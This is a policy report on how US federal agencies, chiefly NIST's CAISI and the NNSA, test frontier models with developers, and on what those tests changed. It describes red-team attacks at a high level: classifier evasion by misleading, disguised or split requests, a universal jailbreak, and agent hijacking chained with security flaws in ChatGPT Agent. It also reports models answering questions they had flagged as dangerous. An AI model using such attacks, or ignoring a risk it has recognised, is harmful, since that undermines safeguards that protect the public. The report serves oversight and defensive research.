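# Coordination between US federal agencies and AI developers on the reliability of frontier models

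## What reliability means here, and which agencies and companies are involved

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. In the United States, private companies build these models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The federal government buys them, worries about what attackers could do with them, and tests some of them before release. Companies agree to nearly all of this testing voluntarily. Fixing many failures takes both an agency and the developer, because an agency that finds a fault usually cannot repair it, and the developer may not know that the fault exists or how much it matters.

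The word "frontier" has no precise definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it for particularly capable general-purpose AI, with no numerical cut-off. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a frontier model from scratch or significantly extends an existing one, for instance by training it further or connecting it to tools. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 introduced a narrower federal category in June 2026, the covered frontier model, which depends only on a model's cyber capabilities.

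### Reliability, capability, security and safety

In this report, reliability is how consistently a model does what its makers intend, and stays within its limits, in ordinary, unusual and hostile conditions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, uses a narrower definition in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). Borrowed from an international standard, it says that a reliable thing performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. NIST uses a separate term, robustness, for maintaining performance when circumstances change.

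*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to split reliability into four parts. Consistency is getting the same result on repeated runs, and robustness is coping with faults and rephrased instructions. Predictability is whether the model can predict when it is likely to fail, and safety means only that failures stay mild. The paper leaves out deliberate attacks. The wider sense of reliability includes them, because much federal testing checks whether a model's limits hold under deliberate attack.

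Capability is what a model can do at all, and it can diverge completely from reliability. Rabanser and colleagues score a model's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the fraction of runs it passes, and average the scores over tasks. A model that always passes scores 1, and one that passes each task half the time scores 0. But a model that always fails also scores 1, so a consistency score means little without the success rate.

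Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, give a good example of capability without reliability. They tested 18 models on 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and let each model try each task twenty times. Software then checked the company's records, so telling a customer about a refund without issuing it counted as a failure. Kimi-K3, a model that anyone can download, succeeded on 57.37% of tasks on a single try, not very far behind Claude Opus 5 at 66.50%. But a business that lets a model process refunds unattended depends on it succeeding every time, and Kimi-K3 got only 17.60% of the tasks right on all twenty tries, against 47.53% for Claude Opus 5.

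The leading models of late 2026 show the same split. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested them on programming work in unfamiliar code, with five runs per task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 is therefore the better model if someone is checking the attempts, and GPT-6 Astra is better if no one is.

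It is less clear how much more reliable models will become as they grow more capable, without special effort. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found only small overall gains in reliability, although the models had become clearly better at judging their own confidence and following rules. They used two benchmarks, and the newest models they tested predate GPT-6 Astra. A later experiment gives some reason to expect greater gains. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), the five models that did best on clean tasks fell from 92.9% to 46.3% when the researchers added hazards to the working environment. Most of that loss came from tasks that a model now failed on every attempt, which looks more like a lack of skill than erratic behaviour. More capable models might avoid some of those failures, and GPT-6 Astra ranked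 fifth on the clean tasks but first on the hazardous ones.

Security means protecting a model and the systems around it from attackers, who may try to steal the model, poison its training data or break into those systems. Safety means avoiding serious harm. The standard that NIST cites defines a safe system as one that does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. A perfectly secure model can still give wrong answers, and a model with no limits could carry out every request without error, including one for help with a weapon.

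### The vocabulary of testing

An evaluation is any systematic assessment of a model's performance, abilities, weaknesses or effects. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before release. Developers run their own, but people outside the development team carry out the ones that involve the government. Red-teaming is adversarial evaluation, which *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes as dedicated people actively looking for vulnerabilities and opportunities for misuse.

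Red-teamers mostly attack safeguards, which are the training, filters, monitoring and access rules a developer uses to try to stop a model from causing or assisting harm. One common safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that sorts messages or outputs, for example into permitted and dangerous, so the developer can block or review the dangerous ones. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should prevent. Because it is an attack, it is a security matter, but a model that produces such output has also failed to stay within its limits.

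Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model and can often remove its safeguards. Some developers release "open-weight" models, meaning that they publish the weights. Nobody can recall published weights, so a later fix reaches only the people who download the new version.

### The federal bodies

No single agency is responsible for frontier models. Many of the bodies involved got their current tasks from Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

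- NIST writes voluntary standards and measures how well technology works. In July 2026 it opened a platform for grading AI models on data that it keeps to itself, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre inside NIST, evaluates models before release and is the industry's main contact in government, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026). It also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who take part in national-security testing.
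- The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military ones, decides which models count as covered frontier models.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal networks and can issue binding security directives to the agencies that run them.
- The Treasury leads the clearinghouse, a body that coordinates the finding and repair of software vulnerabilities among agencies, AI companies and operators of infrastructure.
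- The Department of Energy contains the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the nuclear stockpile. The NNSA has helped Anthropic assess its models for nuclear risks since early 2024, according to Egan, Michaels and Withers in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.
- The Pentagon is a customer, with contracts of $200 million for leading AI companies in July 2025, and it shares in the testing through the NSA, which belongs to it.
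- The General Services Administration (GSA) buys for the rest of the government. It runs USAi, a platform on which agencies try out AI tools, and in March 2026 it signed an agreement with CAISI on how to assess them, as Smith (2026) reported in *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*.
- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees agency spending, and under the June order it looks for grant money for AI tools that detect vulnerabilities.
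- The National Cyber Director, a White House official, has a consulting role in most of the order's cyber tasks, including the clearinghouse and the threshold for covered models.
- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president. Its director, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee in July 2026 that CAISI, then on $10 million a year, could use more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026).
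- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can act when a company misstates what its model does. The June order gives it no task.

Federal responsibility for frontier models has kept shifting, so a company could reasonably be unsure which agency to tell about a fault. Egan and colleagues wanted CAISI to be the lead agency for AI risks, and in May 2026 NIST announced its role as the industry's main contact. A month later, the executive order put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of the new framework for frontier models and gave NIST only a consulting role. In October, Trump announced another body (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). On 3 December, members of an administration AI task force met six companies about a voluntary accord (CNA, *US administration officials met with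 signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

### Why coordination might improve a model

The simplest argument for coordination is that some of the knowledge needed to judge a model's answers is classified. A developer's staff can see that a model answers a question about uranium, but they may not know which details would help someone build a weapon, while officials at the NNSA do. Egan and colleagues make the same point about biological and cyber threats, and CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings.

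The developer has the model, the usage logs and the staff who understand the model best. An outsider testing the public product cannot easily tell whether the model or its safeguards stopped a bad answer. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure what the model could do if the safeguards failed. Only the developer can retrain a closed model.

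An outside tester also has no product to ship. Google promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to report publicly on its systems' capabilities, yet Egan and colleagues note that it published a brief document on Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after launch and a fuller safety evaluation more than a month after. Companies do fix the failures that customers notice, but Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, expects them to neglect expensive research with no quick return, such as work on why models behave in ways nobody predicted. Government institutes do test models, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates the problem when it says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose. But the best evidence that government testers find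 problems comes from the UK. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026), the developers' own documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the UK's AI Security Institute found and none from CAISI.

Finally, companies can learn from failures found at other companies. This helps only if their models fail in similar ways, and there is some evidence that they do. Rabanser and colleagues found that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic clustered together on reliability, with no company clearly ahead. Companies have little commercial reason to tell rivals about flaws, but a public body could pass the information along. Egan and colleagues cite aviation, where accidents fell after a single federal agency replaced divided and weakly enforced oversight in 1958. They concede that aircraft fail in more obvious ways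 than AI models do.

### What could go wrong

The Trump administration has voiced concern about delay more than any other worry. Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that broad overregulation stifles innovation, and American companies fear falling behind Chinese ones. Under the June order, the government may have a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. That wait is a real disadvantage for competing companies, though developers can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the opposite problem, that the review may be too short to identify the risks.

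The risk of leaks is harder to dismiss. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems would attract malicious actors. A copy of a model without its safeguards would presumably attract them more.

Capture means that an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to check. CAISI depends on developers for access to their models, and no law obliges them to grant it, so they could restrict access to the next model if a tester makes trouble. This is a reason for suspicion, but it isn't evidence that anyone has softened a test. Hiring nobody from the industry, the obvious remedy, would rule out most of the people who know how to test these models. Kratsios's answer is to bring them into government for limited tours of duty.

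Officials can also use these channels to apply political pressure. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The government later made Anthropic suspend access to a model, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such steps affect companies' compliance. Developers have good reason not to volunteer for testing if they expect officials to use the results against them.

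### From Executive Order 14110 to the AI Action Plan

Federal policy was mandatory at first. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. It required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and red-team results to the government. This requirement was based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST soon afterwards.

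President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and within days signed another that credited American leadership in AI to free markets and entrepreneurs. The reporting duty ended, but the institute remained. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it CAISI, and NIST later renegotiated its agreements with companies to fit the new policy.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 developed that policy further. It put private companies at the centre of AI development and gave the government a supporting role, which included watching for national-security risks and preparing for incidents. Egan and colleagues called the plan an ambitious foundation but still a high-level blueprint, with open questions about who had the authority to carry it out. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift over these years from AI safety, meaning models that act on human values,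 towards security against outside threats such as cyberattacks. It also notes that some tasks in Trump's order of June 2026 resemble those in the Biden order he had repealed sixteen months earlier.

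## CAISI's agreements to test models before release

CAISI has no power to demand models, so it tests American frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The first two date from 29 August 2024, when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding, which is usually not a binding contract. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after their public release, and would work with the company on research into measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

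The American and British institutes tried out the arrangement within weeks. They jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release, and published reports in November and December 2024. They measured each model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development and compared them with those of models already on the market. OpenAI's o1 performed about as well as those models, except that it solved some cryptography problems in the hacking tests that none of the others had. The testers also tried to get past Claude's built-in safeguards, and in most cases they succeeded. They cautioned that their time and resources had been limited. The reports described what the models could do and did not track any fixes.

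The agreements remained in place after the Biden order on which they were based ended. On 5 May 2026 NIST announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that the older partnerships now reflected the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson says that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under updated memoranda. Neither statement gives the date of the renegotiation or lists the changed terms.

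The stated purpose of the agreements changed. In 2024 NIST wrote about safety risks and ways to reduce them, while in 2026 it wrote about national security, "voluntary product improvements" and keeping the government informed about international competition in AI. The agreements still provided for access to models before and after release. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, described her company's agreement a little more broadly. She said it covered testing Microsoft's frontier models, assessing their safeguards, and reducing risks to national security and large-scale public safety. Microsoft made a similar agreement with the UK institute.

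Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that the announcement came one day after reports that the White House was considering a mandatory review of models before release. The three companies are unlikely to have negotiated the agreements in a day, but they may well have known that a mandatory review was under consideration and could have signed to avoid one.

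### Meta and the open-weight models

Tom's Hardware counted five major American labs, not including Meta, and reported that all five now took part. On 24 June 2026, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a New York Times report that Meta was the only major US developer still outside federal review and that the administration was pushing it to join. Meta said it hoped to sign soon, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026). It is unclear whether Meta or any other developer has signed since.

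Although Meta is only one of six developers, its absence is especially important because it has released open-weight models. Nobody can recall published weights, so testing matters most before release. In August 2026 officials told developers that the other federal testing programme, the voluntary cyber tests planned under the June executive order, would not cover open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*). A federal agency would therefore probably examine such a model before release only under a CAISI agreement.

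### How a test works

Most of the public detail about the procedure comes from the developers. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI published *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic published *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, which describe their work with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Together with NIST's short announcements, these accounts give a fair picture of the procedure, although the details differ between companies and may have changed since.

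OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites on a user's behalf, so that CAISI's team could learn how its parts fit together. Anthropic gave CAISI several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, before using them to protect models such as Claude Opus 4. CAISI also attacked ChatGPT Agent after its public release. Anthropic found that testers who work on a system for months uncover more complex weaknesses than testers who evaluate it once.

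The developer then supplies versions with different levels of protection. Anthropic provided models ranging from no safeguards to the full set, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences. Developers call the unprotected versions "helpful-only" models because they comply with requests that the public version would refuse. Their answers also show what knowledge the model has. Suppose a tester gets past the safeguards and receives a vague, mistaken answer about a pathogen. If the helpful-only version gives the same poor answer, the model lacks the knowledge, but if it gives a good one, the safeguards were still partly working.

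Anthropic also gave government testers documents that it would not show to customers, including the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and the detailed rules on prohibited requests. The testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, which is a large advantage because an attacker who can see the score knows whether each change to a message brings success closer. OpenAI gave UK AISI comparable help and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI noted that real attackers would have none of this help, so some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for them to reach. This access makes the testing more thorough, but it also makes a list of discovered weaknesses a poor guide to how often criminals succeed.

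Some tests need classified information, and the 2026 agreements allow for testing in classified settings. NIST gives no example of such a test, but its *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as leading unclassified evaluations of demonstrable dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. (CAISSI is the centre's third name, adopted by late October 2026. It was called CAISI during nearly all the events described here.) The June 2026 executive order gave a separate set of classified cyber tests to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly, which makes it harder to tell how much classified work remains for CAISI.

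Officials from other agencies participate through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the institute set up in November 2024 with members from the departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. NIST says that evaluators from across government may take part in tests and that they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. NIST doesn't say which agencies joined which tests, or who decides when agencies disagree about how dangerous a model's answer is.

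Finally, the testers tell the developer what they found. In the cases on record, they did this throughout the testing rather than in a report at the end. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open with the government teams during critical phases. OpenAI met UK AISI about once a week from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, and built special configurations of its systems in response to the testers' findings. Usually, UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again.

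### What CAISI publishes

According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Few of these evaluations are public. NIST does not say how many found a serious weakness or how many led to a fix. It also does not say what it counts as one evaluation, so a week of automated questions and three months of attacks by experts could each count as one.

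CAISI's best-known published reports concern Chinese models, which it can download without permission. One example is its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, which covers an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is about six months older, and its hacking abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which is about four months older. In its summary of the assessment, NIST (2026) says that GLM-5.2 may resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but that anyone running their own copy can still get around the safeguards.

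Outsiders can challenge a report like that because CAISI describes its methods and gives error margins for its results. For American models tested under the agreements, the public mostly has to rely on the developer's account.

In June 2026 it became unclear whether CAISI would keep publishing its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had directed CAISI to pause public reports on these reviews while the government implemented the new executive order, though CAISI would keep testing internally. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. In his letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he argues that open findings help later researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese platforms. Both CAISI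 evaluations he cites are of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Three weeks later NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment. Either the pause was short, or it didn't apply to Chinese models. The second would be worse for reliability, because the agency could publish the faults of models it cannot fix while staying silent about those it can help fix. There is a decent argument for withholding details of an unrepaired weakness, since attackers could use them, but it no longer applies once the developer has made the repair.

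### What the tests changed

ChatGPT Agent is the clearest case of a CAISI test leading to a repair. In July 2025, a CAISI team with experience in cybersecurity and AI agents found two previously unknown security flaws in the product. According to OpenAI, the flaws could, under certain circumstances, have let a sophisticated attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in.

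CAISI at first thought the flaws were harmless because other protections would prevent attackers from exploiting them. Then the team combined the flaws with agent hijacking, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent reads while it works. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

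A conventional security tester might well have dismissed the two flaws, as CAISI itself did at first, and a specialist in jailbreaks might never have looked for them. OpenAI credits the team's mix of skills. The team also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. The case is a weaker example of testing before release, because CAISI had early access but attacked the product after launch, so users were apparently exposed to the flaws for a time.

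Anthropic's account covers more weaknesses in less detail. Government testers found that misleading text could fool early versions of its classifiers, and that disguised or broken-up requests could get past them. Anthropic says it patched the first weakness and improved its detection of the second. The testers also built an automated system that kept refining an attack until it worked, and Anthropic was still using the results to strengthen its safeguards when it published the account.

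The testers also developed a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many different harmful requests. Anthropic concluded that blocking that one method would leave the underlying weakness in place, so it restructured the whole design of its safeguards. This is a bigger change than anything OpenAI attributes to CAISI, and it is the best evidence that government testers can alter how a developer builds its defences. Anthropic doesn't say how long the redesign took or how well the new design resisted the same attack. It also doesn't separate the American findings from the British ones, so CAISI may deserve most of the credit or very little of it.

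Improvements to OpenAI's biological safeguards are easier to attribute, because UK AISI did that testing. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led the company to change the product, change how it enforced its rules, and retrain its classifiers. UK AISI judged the full system substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal attack then took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker before they found one. This shows what the same kind of agreement can produce when testers get months of close access, though it isn't evidence for CAISI.

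### How far to trust these accounts

The repairs almost certainly happened, because a company would be unlikely to invent an embarrassing flaw that let strangers take over its customers' sessions. The governments involved have also endorsed the accounts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says that CAISI's research led to concrete security improvements, and UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave it in-depth access, including to non-public tools and safeguard details.

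However, both agencies refer readers to the companies' posts for details, so the only detailed accounts of CAISI's successes come from the companies whose products it was testing. Those companies chose what to include, and they had an obvious interest in picking faults they had already fixed. If CAISI found a weakness that a developer declined to repair, readers would not learn of it from these posts.

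OpenAI has since set out what a trustworthy assessment should disclose in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. The list includes the exact system tested, the tools it could use, the methods testers used to draw out its abilities, the resources they had and the checks they made on the results. OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT Agent test falls short of this standard because it gives a success rate of about 50% but not the number of attempts. Readers cannot tell whether the attack worked in 5 of 10 attempts or 500 of 1,000.

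It is hard to tell how much difference CAISI's testing made, because government testers were only one of several groups looking for faults. OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns, and Anthropic runs public bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. Without CAISI, someone else might have found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent a month later, or a criminal might have found them. A single case can't show which would have happened, and nobody has compared models that went through CAISI's tests with similar models that did not. Meta would be the natural comparison among the large American developers, but its models differ from the others in too many ways for the result to mean much.

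The later evidence for CAISI is even thinner. In the 2026 model documents that Transformer examined, companies don't credit it with finding any vulnerabilities. The companies may have chosen not to publish its findings, or the results may be classified. CAISI, whose budget is much smaller than its task requires, may also not be finding much.

One recent project would allow a better measurement. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, made a research agreement with the centre in February 2025. In October 2026 it published the first result, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem. The government chose the subject, and the questions concern realistic work that could serve good or bad ends, such as methods of synthesis. Scale tried them on about 30 frontier models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the models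 were generally right about half the time, and the best was right about 67% of the time. The models also answered most of the questions they had marked as potentially dangerous. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such pattern.

A model that recognises a risk and ignores it is unreliable, because it isn't keeping consistently to any limit. This behaviour appears across the industry, so a public body is well placed to raise it with every developer at once. If CAISI puts the same questions to each company's next model, it can tell whether the behaviour has changed. It still won't know why, but a measured change would be a firmer result than anything in the accounts of September 2025.

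The repairs in those accounts all concern resistance to attack, not errors in ordinary work, which are the kind of failure most users encounter.

### What follows a bad result

If CAISI finds a week before a launch that a model's safeguards fail easily, it can tell the developer and discuss the finding with other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce. The developer then decides whether to repair the model, delay it or release it as it is. NIST has announced no level of risk at which a release should wait and no deadline for repairs.

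This has mattered less so far than one might fear, because the developers have fixed what they say the testers found. But most of those fixes were in the companies' interest, and some took little work. OpenAI did not need a rule to make it spend one business day fixing a vulnerability in its product. A rule would matter when a fix takes months and a rival is about to launch, and the accounts of 2025 offer no evidence about that situation. Anthropic's redesign was presumably expensive, but Anthropic does not say that it held back a model to complete it.

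A bill in Congress would make government review before release mandatory for certain powerful models. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to these models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, with a possible extension of another 30. Developers would then generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

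The bill would specify what happens after a bad test result, but it would also weaken the kind of testing that has worked best. Anthropic voluntarily gave the government its list of known weaknesses and the live scores of its classifiers. A company that expected each discovery to delay a launch would have a strong incentive to share as little as possible. But the voluntary system depends on goodwill that companies can withdraw, and Meta had stayed out of it for nearly two years after the first agreements without any formal penalty. It is hard to say whether losing companies' openness would do more harm than continuing to rely on their goodwill.

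Developers also have to work out which federal tester they are dealing with. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the June order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. By early August the White House had settled the details of its separate cyber tests but did not disclose the measures or how it would report results, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). OpenAI asked the administration to put the Commerce Department's specialists at the centre of any such testing. A company's request for a particular examiner deserves some suspicion, but this one has a reasonable basis, since CAISI's staff had spent two years learning how OpenAI's systems work and a new team would have to start again.

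### Trade secrets and the OpenMined project

A developer that takes part fully gives CAISI an unprotected copy of a frontier model and details of its safeguards. These would be very valuable to a competitor and possibly more valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Even a company that trusts CAISI's staff may not trust that every computer they use is secure.

The government also cannot give developers classified test questions, and there is reason to guard even unclassified ones. Once a test circulates widely, models learn its answers and score higher without becoming more capable. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company had withheld DualChem's data for this reason and made sure no model had seen it before. Developers and testers would each like to keep their own material in-house, but a test has to bring the model and the questions together.

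On 27 March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation that makes free software for computing on data that its owners will not release. The agreement aims to carry out rigorous evaluations while keeping the model, the data or the test itself confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). NIST lists intellectual property, data protection and national security among the reasons for secrecy.

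According to ExecutiveGov, the work will draw on PySyft, an OpenMined program that lets researchers analyse non-public information without seeing it. In the usual arrangement, the owner keeps the data on its own server and gives the researcher a sample of made-up data with the same structure. The researcher uses the sample to write the analysis code, then sends the code to the owner. The owner checks it, runs it on the real data and returns only the result.

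The developer of a frontier model could run CAISI's test on its own machines and send back the scores. That would protect the model's weights but could expose the test questions to the developer. Protecting both requires running the test somewhere neither side can look, such as a sealed area of a processor whose contents stay encrypted even from the people who operate the machine. The model and the questions would enter encrypted, and only the agreed scores would come out. CAISI would also need proof that the model inside was the one the company meant to sell, since a developer could otherwise submit a better-behaved version. NIST hasn't said which design it will use.

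This approach suits a fixed list of scored questions much better than it suits red-teaming. The government testers found Anthropic's deeper weaknesses because they could read the design documents, watch the classifiers' scores and change their approach from hour to hour, all of which depended on the developer showing them more. A sealed test could still bring in a company that would otherwise refuse to be examined, or let the government use questions it would never hand over. For now the approach is a research project, and the uses that NIST mentions are voluntary standards and measuring AI's effects on work and productivity. The announcement does not mention testing frontier models before release.

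## The nuclear-weapons classifier built by Anthropic and the Department of Energy

On 21 August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier that flags conversations in which someone may be using its model Claude to help develop a nuclear weapon. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and the Energy Department's national laboratories, some of which design American warheads. Anthropic and the NNSA worked together without revealing their secrets. The agency described the warning signs of a dangerous conversation but kept the classified details to itself.

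Legitimate and dangerous questions about nuclear physics overlap because the same principles explain a power reactor and a bomb. A model that refused every question about fission would refuse engineering students with legitimate questions. The NNSA's experts could distinguish dangerous questions more precisely, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes information about nuclear weapon design secret unless the government releases it, so they could not lawfully share it with Anthropic staff who lacked security clearances. The NNSA also could not see what people asked Claude, because Anthropic had to protect its users' data.

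### How they built it

The project began in April 2024, when the NNSA started red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret computing environment. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in such a setting. The pilot ran until February 2025 and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released two months after the testing began. Anthropic did not disclose the findings because the subject was too sensitive. Axios doubted at the time whether such partnerships would survive the change of president, but this one did and later produced a safeguard.

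After about a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that help distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to see it, which is possible because an official can tell a company that a certain kind of question is worrying without revealing the answer.

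Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. Testing it by showing the NNSA real conversations would have exposed users' data, so Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some dangerous and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic refined the classifier in response, and the two organizations repeated the cycle.

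Next, Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's real traffic, where conversations were more varied than the artificial ones. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about the news. Anthropic found and corrected these mistakes during review, using a second tool that summarises several flagged conversations together to take more context into account. Anthropic doesn't say whether it retrained the classifier afterwards, or whether a flag stops Claude from answering. It describes the classifier as an experimental part of its monitoring for misuse, so the project added a safeguard around Claude and may not have changed the model itself.

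### The published test results

In preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8% of the artificial queries about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms on the harmless queries. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the exact number of prompts, but FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300.

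Every error was a dangerous prompt that the classifier missed. These errors made up 5.2% of the dangerous prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts must have been dangerous. If the percentages come from a set of about 300 prompts, it contained roughly 220 dangerous prompts and only 80 harmless ones.

The detection rate is reasonably precise for prompts of this kind, with a margin of error from about 91% to 97% based on 220 prompts. It is a much weaker guide to how the classifier would perform against a real attacker. Anthropic acknowledges that the artificial prompts were clear examples, while real conversations are often ambiguous. Someone seeking help with a weapon could also disguise a request or split it up, as government testers did with Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic doesn't say whether the final figures come from prompts it had already used to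 refine the classifier. If they do, they probably overstate its performance.

During routine tests, Anthropic's red-teamers sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and the classifier flagged them. This is some evidence that it works on the live product, at least against people who make little effort to hide what they want. Anthropic has no comparable way to count the dangerous conversations that the classifier missed.

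### Why the false-alarm rate matters so much

If one conversation in 100,000 were dangerous, 10 million conversations would include 100 dangerous ones, and the classifier would catch about 95 of them at its published detection rate. The one-in-100,000 figure is only an assumption, although Anthropic does say that nuclear conversations are rare. The usefulness of the classifier's alarms would depend on how often it wrongly flagged the other 9,999,900 conversations.

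| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

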